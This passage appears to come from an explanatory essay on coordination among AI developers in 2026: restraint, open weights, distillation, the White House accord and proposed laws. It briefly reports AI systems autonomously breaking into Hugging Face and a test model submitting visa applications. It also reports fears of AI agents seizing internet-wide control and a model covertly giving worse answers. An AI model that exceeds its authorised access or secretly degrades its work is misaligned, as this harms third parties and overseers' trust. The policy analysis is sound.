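This reply means that the right amount of caution depends on which way a group already leans. A group already reluctant to act alone would become too cautious if it followed their advice. Companies that profit from keeping their models closed may well be reluctant in this way about publishing weights. But they have a commercial interest in developing the next model quickly, so the case for restraint is stronger there.

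### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Nobody can recall published model weights, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse is worse for actions that can't be undone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

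Publishing a model can't be undone, which is a reason to wait even when the expected benefit is positive. Suppose that publishing a model has a 90% chance of benefiting outsiders by 20 and a 10% chance of harming them by 100. Publishing it today is worth 8 on average (18 minus 10). Now suppose that six months of hosted access would show whether the model is beneficial or harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 20 to 18. The developer could then publish the model only if it was safe, which is worth 16.2 on average (90% of 18), about twice as much as publishing today.

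Waiting is valuable here only because the developer learns something. If the developer learned nothing in those six months and published anyway, outsiders would get 6.2 instead of 8. The benefit of waiting also disappears if a rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, which is why supporters want developers to wait together.

The argument is strongest for model weights and for secret findings, such as a method of breaking encryption. It is weaker for hosted models, which a provider can withdraw, although nobody can undo earlier attacks. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a cure arrives.

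When other companies signed a statement in July 2026 defending open development, Anthropic published its own position instead. According to Willison (2026), Amodei warned that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than American companies. He wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but said Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models.

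### The petition and the essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

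akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers that day. It had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the beginning of August the total had reached 1,324, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported that some signers worked at Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral.

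The signers wanted the option of slowing down later, with someone neutral to check that every company was doing it. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause". Their request concerned the pace of development, not the publication of weights.

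So many signatures from rival companies are good evidence that the worry is sincere and widespread, but weaker evidence that it is correct, just as five developers who use the same safety test are little better than one. Nearly half the initial signers worked for the same company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls AI safety "a very small world", and many of the other signers would have seen the same research and talked to the same people.

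In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, which had convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents with similar aims could do enormous damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take control of computers across the entire internet.

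He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

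He proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had. He did not propose that companies stop training models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rival executives responded within nine hours.

| Executive | Position | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed all three steps | Step 1, whatever rivals do |
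| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None reported |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | None in the post that Berkowitz quoted |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Right direction, but the details need work | None reported |

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman also told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing development, but this was not a promise to do so. None of the four had committed to the limits in step 2, which are the part of the plan that would slow development, since step 1 only allows outside monitoring.

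That could still help outsiders, who cannot see for themselves whether a company is using its time well. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose large fines. He also expects that evaluators who earn much less than the people around them will apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check.

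### How much time there is to gain

Amodei limits the slowdown to the lead American companies have over China. If democratic countries slowed down more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would move ahead, take the risks American companies had avoided, and perhaps give China military dominance. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had the same worry but went further, saying "We can't pause."

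This limit makes the plan less certain to deliver the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If the lead is only six months, step 2 can provide six months at most, and the rest has to come from an agreement with China or from measures that lengthen the lead, such as the controls on exports to China that he supports. People outside the agreement would then depend on step 3, the step that companies can do least about.

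The size of the lead is also hard to define. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it is supposed to lead in. One country could have the better model while the other has more factories, robots and engineers. He also warns that China might see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it was too late, for example against Taiwan. In that case, protecting the lead could endanger people who had no say in it.

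### Why a worried company does not simply stop

If Amodei believes all this, Anthropic could stop without waiting for anyone. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, and said that if they didn't, their proposals were a bid for rules that suited them. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

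The curse is part of the answer. If one of the five developers in the example shuts down, the chance that at least one developer publishes the dangerous model falls only from 41% to 34%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the company most willing to stop is likely to be one of the most careful. If that company had only a 2% chance of making the mistake, its closure would reduce the total risk from 36% to 34%. Outsiders would gain very little, and would lose whatever that company did to make the others safer.

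In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks people who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, so if the one developer in five that slows down is the leader, the others could slow too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

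The reasons against stopping apply less strongly to slowing down a little. OpenAI paused part of its development after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to ruin the company.

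Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic chose for itself. He may think that a company waiting that long alone would lose too much to its competitors. A critic could equally say that Anthropic would rather not wait that long until its rivals have to as well.

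## The case that joint restrictions protect the companies themselves

Sceptics point out that keeping weights private benefits a company commercially even if it makes nobody safer. The company earns revenue from hosted access, its customers come to depend on that access, and it keeps control over the products they build. A company that cared only about money would therefore adopt the same restriction, and would probably give safety as the reason. So a profitable restriction is weak evidence that the company considered outsiders, even if it comes with a good safety argument.

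As a rough illustration, suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care about outsiders or only about profit. If either kind of company would adopt a profitable restriction 90% of the time, seeing one adopted leaves the observer's estimate at 50%. But if a caring company would adopt a money-losing restriction 60% of the time and a selfish one only 10% of the time, a company that adopts it has an 86% chance of being the caring kind (0.6 out of 0.7). Sceptics also can't treat the profitable restriction as evidence of bad faith, because both kinds of company are equally likely to adopt it.

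### Five critics of the laboratories

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. According to Fortune (2026), the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate its competitors. Sacks was already saying this in October 2025, when *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported his claim that the company was behind a "state regulatory frenzy" that harmed start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (The Decoder).

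The economic argument behind the charge is that a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If a compulsory safety test costs $5 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of it on the test, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. Sacks has allowed that Anthropic's motive may be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), but the burden on the start-up is the same whatever the motive. In August he extended the argument to voluntary standards, which he called a "Trojan horse" because they could later become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage (Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026)). In September he accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026)).

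Amodei responds that only sufficiently capable models should need testing, and he has praised proposals that exempt start-ups and universities. That would spare most small companies, but not one that caught up with the leaders, the kind of competitor they have most reason to fear.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist formerly of Google Brain, objects to terms that stop customers from building competing models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how customers could use the model to develop rival language models. At first, when Anthropic detected such work, it had Fable give worse answers and didn't tell the user. After complaints, Anthropic began telling users but kept the restriction. Ng accepted the limits on hacking and biological weapons, but he compared this one to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools. He also pointed out that Anthropic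 had benefited from research that Google Brain published freely.

Anthropic argued that it was unsafe for others to advance AI. But if AI research is dangerous, it is also dangerous inside Anthropic, which produces 80% of its code with its own AI tool, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The 14-day wait Anthropic imposed on itself in November addresses only a small part of this concern. One company wrote the Fable terms, so they are not a joint restriction. But if every leading developer adopted similar terms, a start-up would have no leading hosted model to work with, even if the developers had never discussed them.

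Dave Karpf argues that Amodei should not set the pace of AI development, because his moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Karpf says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already has. He compares the proposed evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

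Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants the government to set the pace through liability and strict enforcement. He expects companies would slow themselves down if they had to pay whenever their products hacked a website. He also predicts that the industry will not demand harsh penalties for itself, but the evidence is partly against him. In June, Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Sacks would see that proposal as a better way to protect established companies from competitors.

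Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao are more concerned with the terms on which rivals talk to each other. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao still want the companies to discuss safety, within a structure that would serve until "real leadership arrives in Washington". They therefore separate whether rivals should discuss safety from whether they need protection from competition law to do it, two questions that the companies' request tends to merge.

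### Sharing information about copying

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's joint work against distillation is a good test of the sceptics' argument, because distillation can harm both the public and the companies. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of one kind of programming. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has said Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3. If he is right, Anthropic lost part of its lead to a cheaper competitor, and anyone who downloads K3 gets some of Fable's abilities without the checks Anthropic runs on its own servers.

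Companies also have a good reason to work on this together, because someone who spreads requests across three providers may look like an ordinary customer to each. The providers could notice the pattern by comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and hashed prompts (scrambled versions of requests that show a match without revealing the text).

Deciding what counts as wrongdoing is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes distillation as authorised when a company copies its own model, or when an open model's licence permits copying. "Adversarial" distillation is often covert and often breaks the developer's terms of use. Bloomberg Law reported that the three companies were looking for distillation attempts that violated their terms. But the companies write those terms, so they can turn a competitor's ordinary research into a violation by changing a contract.

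The Forum says it does not want to discourage legitimate research, and admits that every copying method it lists also has harmless uses. A university laboratory could therefore be mistaken for a copier. If three providers shared their suspicions and each closed the laboratory's account, it would lose access to the leading hosted models without any proof of copying. The Forum's list of abilities that copiers target is also broad. It includes advanced coding, which is obviously connected to cyberattacks, but also general reasoning, which is most of what customers pay for.

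If the companies cared only about safety, they would have reason to warn start-ups too, because a copy of a start-up's model could be just as dangerous. They would also worry less about a copy that kept strong safeguards, whereas a company that cared only about sales would worry about safe and dangerous copies equally. The Forum's exchange of jailbreaks and security flaws is better evidence of concern for outsiders because it helps a member's rivals fix their products, although every member also gains if the industry avoids a scandal.

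### The July dispute over open weights

Moonshot's plan to publish Kimi K3's weights alarmed Washington, and some officials considered stopping American companies from using Chinese open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models and stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of them. OpenAI had also warned about distillation.

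The headline goes further than OpenAI did. A spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open models "are not an argument against openness", and that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework. OpenAI also has an open model of its own. But the company did not explain how the framework would work, and it could require anything from a quick test to a licence that few open developers could get.

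Axios described similar warnings from the two companies, not an agreement between them, and they soon took different sides. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The letter accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. It also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Google and OpenAI first abstained but signed over the weekend, and Anthropic did not sign.

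In his reply of 27 July, Amodei opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that it would not stop criminals, who are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also doubted that wide access always favours defenders. He argued in Anthropic's statement that, in biology, an attacker might use a capable model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

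Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Each could help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action on distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and testing may burden open developers more, because they cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. But he opposed a ban, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly. A sceptic might reply that he risked little by opposing it if he thought it unlikely.

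The companies also disagreed about rules for themselves. Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a later version without that requirement. This disagreement makes it harder to treat the July warnings as one joint strategy. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to keep the advantages of openness while building an emergency brake. That position also suits OpenAI's business, since it sells closed models and publishes an open one.

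### What researchers and smaller companies would lose

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies asked the Trump administration not to restrict these models. Start-ups among them said they could use cheap Chinese models instead of buying expensive usage credits from American providers, according to AskFuzz.

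Price is only part of the appeal of open models. A company that runs an open model on its own computers keeps the model even if the developer changes the terms or goes out of business. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible, but says that open models remain important for analysing sensitive data, for regulated work and for authorised security testing.

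The loss could be greater in poorer countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count that found public cloud centres with GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI, in only 30 countries. A government without such chips can still download a small open model and adapt it. Gomes expects that if restrictions remove this option, people will turn to informal tools and to providers outside Western rules, with less oversight. As evidence, he cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey shows how easily people ignore a workplace ban, but not that restricting open models would increase the total harm.

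Björkegren looked for signs of what investors expect from open and closed models. The study tracks yields on long-term US government bonds from 15 trading days before to 15 days after each of 47 releases (23 open and 24 closed) from late 2022 to 2025. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Across all releases, the effect was roughly zero.

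Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to have different economic effects, for example because different people will gain, or because companies borrow to build their own systems around open models. Other news may also have coincided with the releases. Evidence that open releases reduce the share prices of American AI companies would be more useful to the sceptics. Björkegren found hints of this, but the data were too noisy for a firm conclusion. None of the results shows why a company keeps its weights private.

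### Replies to the sceptics

A restriction can increase a company's profits and still protect people. In the earlier invented example, outsiders gained 15 from withholding the most harmful model, so they would still benefit overall if higher prices cost them less than 15. They might reasonably accept that trade even if the company did not care about them.

Some restrictions also cost the companies that adopt them revenue. Anthropic gave up sales when it limited Mythos Preview to chosen firms, although critics quoted by ProMarket suspect that the security concerns were a marketing gimmick. Altman made a similar joke about a company that announces a bomb and then sells bomb shelters. But Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* notes that the White House believed Anthropic's warnings and blocked Fable, the supposedly safer version, for 18 days.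 Heritage still suspects regulatory capture, and the warnings may have been a commercial strategy that failed, but the block is hard to explain as part of a successful one.

Openness can be just as profitable as restriction. The State of AI notes that Nvidia, which signed the July letter, sells chips to everyone, so it gains when more companies run their own models. Microsoft and Amazon, which also signed, rent out the computers to run them on. Sacks may have interests of his own. He and his investment firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings, but Gizmodo reports that questions about his position have continued. If profiting from a restriction makes it weak evidence of concern for outsiders, the same reasoning applies to campaigns against restrictions by those who profit from openness.

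### How to test a motive

Outsiders can judge a joint restriction by how it works, even though they cannot see what executives think. The restriction is better evidence that the companies care about others if it costs them money, covers only the danger they describe, and ends when that danger ends.

| Restriction | Cost to its makers | How narrow it is | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about distillation | Low; it protects sales | Covers copying that breaks the companies' own terms | No end date reported |
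| Anthropic's limit on building rivals with Fable 5 | Some lost customers, but fewer competitors | Broad; affects ordinary AI research | No end date reported |
| Anthropic's limit on Mythos Preview | Lost sales, perhaps offset by publicity | One model with powerful hacking abilities | When safeguards are adequate; Fable, a more guarded version, followed in June |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model to improve the next | Some delay | One use of each new model | After 14 days |

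The first two restrictions do worst. Only the first is joint, and the two that do best are a single company's choices, so those two give little evidence of how a coalition would behave. It is also hard for outsiders to judge what a restriction costs a company, because the company can lose sales today and earn them back through a better reputation. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the 14-day wait.

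Outside review can help with this, if the reviewers are independent and can see the restriction. Fable's reduction in quality was hidden, so it failed the second condition. ProMarket suggests that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the government's view of a planned collaboration before it starts. A review by people from the same industry would be less reassuring. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that reduced competition. The AI Now Institute complains that the industry has led most AI safety efforts, and that companies such as Scale AI helped set the standards used by government safety institutes.

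A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would make some of these tests legal conditions for protection from antitrust law. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed security risk. They would also need internal controls on other uses of the information they shared, and would have to notify the Justice Department before jointly delaying a model. The list covers distillation by China and three other countries when it seriously threatens national security, so it would not cover distillation by an American start-up that had merely broken a contract.

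The exclusive-purpose condition is the strictest, and work against distillation may have trouble meeting it because a company may want both to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and to protect its sales. If courts read the condition literally, they could deny protection to useful cooperation. But if they ignored the commercial purpose whenever a company also had a safety purpose, the condition would exclude almost nobody.

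## The case for rules that bind everyone

A coalition's members may consider the interests of people outside it, but those people cannot require them to keep doing so. Some critics conclude that only a law or regulation that binds every developer in a jurisdiction can reliably protect outsiders. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, took this view after the White House accord of September 2026. He said that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, "whose costs are borne by the American people", according to the Associated Press.

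A well-meaning coalition could still treat outsiders better than a badly drafted law would. The argument is that outsiders can't count on it.

### Five differences between a promise and a law

| Question | Coalition | Population-wide rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests have a voice? | Members', and outsiders' if members choose to consult them | Voters', and those of anyone able to lobby, comment or sue |
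| Whom does it bind? | Developers that agreed | Every developer in the jurisdiction |
| What happens to violators? | Criticism or expulsion | Fines, court orders or prosecution |
| Who can change the terms? | The members | Lawmakers, regulators and courts |
| How fast and well informed is the decision? | Usually fast, by people who know the models | Usually slow, by people who rely on others for information |

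A household whose water supply might fail has no seat in a coalition of developers, but in a democracy it has a vote, and its representative can question developers in public. Its influence is limited because it has only a little at stake in any one rule about AI, while a few companies have billions at stake and hire lobbyists, but those companies cannot take away its vote.

The second difference matters most when some developers refuse to cooperate. In the earlier example, a dangerous model had a 21% chance of being released when three of the five developers followed a majority vote and two decided alone. Suppose instead that there is no coalition, but a government agency must approve any release. The agency has the same 10% chance of being wrong as each developer, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. The dangerous model is released only if at least one developer misjudges it (a 41%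 chance) and the agency does too (a 10% chance), so the chance of release is 4.1%.

The agency would also wrongly block 10% of safe models, compared with about 0.03% under the partial coalition. If all five developers joined the coalition and voted, they would make each kind of mistake less often than the agency, with a 0.9% chance of each. The agency's advantage in this example comes entirely from its power over developers that won't join.

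Penalties deter violations only if they are large enough. In the example with four developers, a member that broke the agreement and released its model gained 7 (8 in revenue minus its own cost of 1). If it had a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed 14 to deter it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion. Anthropic's proposal in June to tie penalties to global revenue would avoid this problem. A coalition can't fine anyone unless its members agree to it in advance, and AI companies have an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary commitments.

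Older laws can also apply to AI companies that have promised nothing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, which alleges that the company broke a California computer fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible even though its models acted autonomously. If they succeed, every developer will have more reason to prevent such an intrusion, but this kind of lawsuit can only be brought after the harm has occurred.

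Members of a coalition can rewrite their terms whenever they agree to, and some government rules change almost as easily as a company's policy. Outsiders who want lasting protection therefore need a statute, since a legislature usually has to act in public to change one. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. His order of 2 June 2026, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) called "a full circle", created a voluntary review of advanced models before release.

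### What companies do better

Self-restraint is faster and better informed than binding rules. A developer is the first to learn what its new model can do, and it can hold the model back the same day. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns without needing a hearing or vote.

Lawmakers have trouble keeping up with AI. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in a House task force report that was less than two years old. Trump has also argued that the models' complexity makes them very hard for outsiders to examine.

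But a company can know about a danger and do nothing. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Executives had called for quicker testing, and the testing did not include adequate security checks. An agency with the same warnings would have had less to gain from hurrying.

A law can leave many technical decisions to specialists. Lawmakers could, for example, require an independent test and let specialists update it as models change. This makes the law less likely to go out of date, but it gives the specialists much of the power, and many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

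### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord of 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. It has two names in circulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company made four commitments:

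1. It will set up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to stop them from hacking.
2. It will have an internal team that monitors model safety.
3. It will hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. It will have a committee of its board review what the internal and external auditors find.

None of these commitments limits who may use a model or whether a company may publish its weights. The first concerns access only in that it requires keeping models out of other people's computer systems. Meta could keep all four commitments and still publish a model's weights, as it did with Llama. The accord could help outsiders by preventing another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but it gives excluded defenders no new access and does not delay criminals who use open models.

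Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that broke its word would risk its reputation and its relationship with the president, but the accord contains no fine. The company might also face some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against companies that deceive the public about what they do. But when Trump listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

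The president signed the accord, but it is a promise among companies, and outsiders had little part in writing it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea while talking to Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft before the White House lunch, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. The process took about a week, far less time than passing a law would have taken. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, so the accord does not bind either company.

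The original one-page text had no timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed on dates with a White House task force that Trump had set up to oversee AI. By 31 December, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold its board committee's first meeting. The dates are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

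The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but they do not specify how demanding the controls must be. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Both could be right, since a company with no external auditor would improve by hiring one, even if it chose what the auditor looked at.

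### The restrictions of June and July

In June, ten days after Trump created the voluntary review, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It based the order on export control law, which restricts which sensitive technologies may leave the country. That law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which helps explain why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

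Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, although the controls barred only foreigners from using them. An American hospital that used Fable 5 therefore lost access just as a Canadian one did, until the controls ended 18 days later.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted partners, so no export order was necessary. Everyone else had to wait until OpenAI released the model more widely.

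These cases complicate the argument for rules that bind everyone. The June order had the force of law but named only one company, so a rival could keep selling a similar model. The government also issued an order to Anthropic but a request to OpenAI, although it was worried about powerful models in both cases. A general law is attractive partly because companies know the rules beforehand and officials have to apply the same rules to everyone.

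The order also gave outsiders, such as the affected hospitals and researchers, no more say than a decision by Anthropic alone would have. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the Commerce Department's export powers, exempts decisions made under those powers from the usual requirement for public notice and comment. It also closes the ordinary route for challenging an agency's decision in court, so a customer has to find another legal argument.

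But the government acted quickly, which weakens the idea that companies are always faster. Officials can act within days if they do not have to consult anyone, and so can a single company. Decisions slow down when the people making them have to listen to others, whether coalition members or the public. In October, two weeks after the accord, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, after an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's broader study is slower. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about the middle of February, to work out how the government should respond to AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

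### Three proposals for a law

Amodei has asked for legislation twice in 2026. In June he proposed compulsory testing, and in his November essay he offered a set of principles. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI that is superintelligent or has certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

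| Proposal | Main rule | What developers could still do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June proposal | Independent safety tests for sufficiently capable models; the government could block those that fail | Release any model that passes | Not law |
| Amodei's November essay | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve the next one | Use the new model for other purposes | Not law |
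| Sanders-Casar bill | A ban on superintelligence and its precursors, a pause in advanced development, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Work on less advanced AI | Introduced, but not law |

Each proposal could go wrong in a different way. Compulsory testing protects outsiders only if the test finds the danger, and if a safe and useful model fails the test, they lose access to it. Open-weight models have to be tested before their weights are published.

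A compulsory wait requires less judgment because officials do not have to decide which models are dangerous, but it delays safe and dangerous work equally. It helps only if developers learn something in the meantime. If Anthropic limited its own wait to 14 days because its rivals did not have to wait at all, the difference between the two periods roughly measures what a binding rule could add.

The Sanders-Casar bill would protect outsiders best if superintelligence is as dangerous as the bill's supporters fear and other countries also stop. If the danger is smaller, the bill would harm them most, by depriving them of whatever cures and other benefits the banned systems might have produced. The bill's effects also depend heavily on the definition of a precursor. Reason objects that the bill would make some of today's AI illegal, in which case people would lose products they already use.

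None of the three is close to becoming law. In September, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. The Sanders-Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. State legislatures have been more active, but they have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions about people.

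A federal law would also appeal to developers that want to cooperate, because companies run less antitrust risk when they obey a legal requirement than when they agree on the same restriction themselves.

### A government is a partial group too

The main objection to relying on government is that governments also leave people out, just as a coalition leaves out non-members. A national government considers the interests of its residents, or at least its voters, and most people affected by a leading AI model live in other countries.

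One way to compare decision-makers is by the weight that each gives to each person. If a decision changes person i's welfare by eᵢ, and the decision-maker gives that person a weight of wᵢ, the decision-maker chooses whatever makes this sum largest:

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

A selfish coalition gives its members a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, a purely national government gives residents 1 and foreigners 0, and the imaginary planner gives everyone 1. Real companies and governments are somewhere in between, so they differ only by degree in this respect.

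Counting more people doesn't guarantee a better decision. The four developers in the earlier example together gain 8 and lose 10 if one of them releases a model. Release also harms outsiders around the world by H and benefits them by B. If all four developers are in one country, its government counts only the parts of H and B that fall on its own residents.

| Harm and benefit to outsiders worldwide | Residents' share | Coalition's choice | Government's choice | Planner's choice |
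|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 40, B = 25 | 25% of harm, 60% of benefit | Withhold (8 against 10) | Release (23 against 20) | Withhold (33 against 50) |
| H = 10, B = 25 | 80% of harm, 20% of benefit | Withhold (8 against 10) | Withhold (13 against 18) | Release (33 against 20) |
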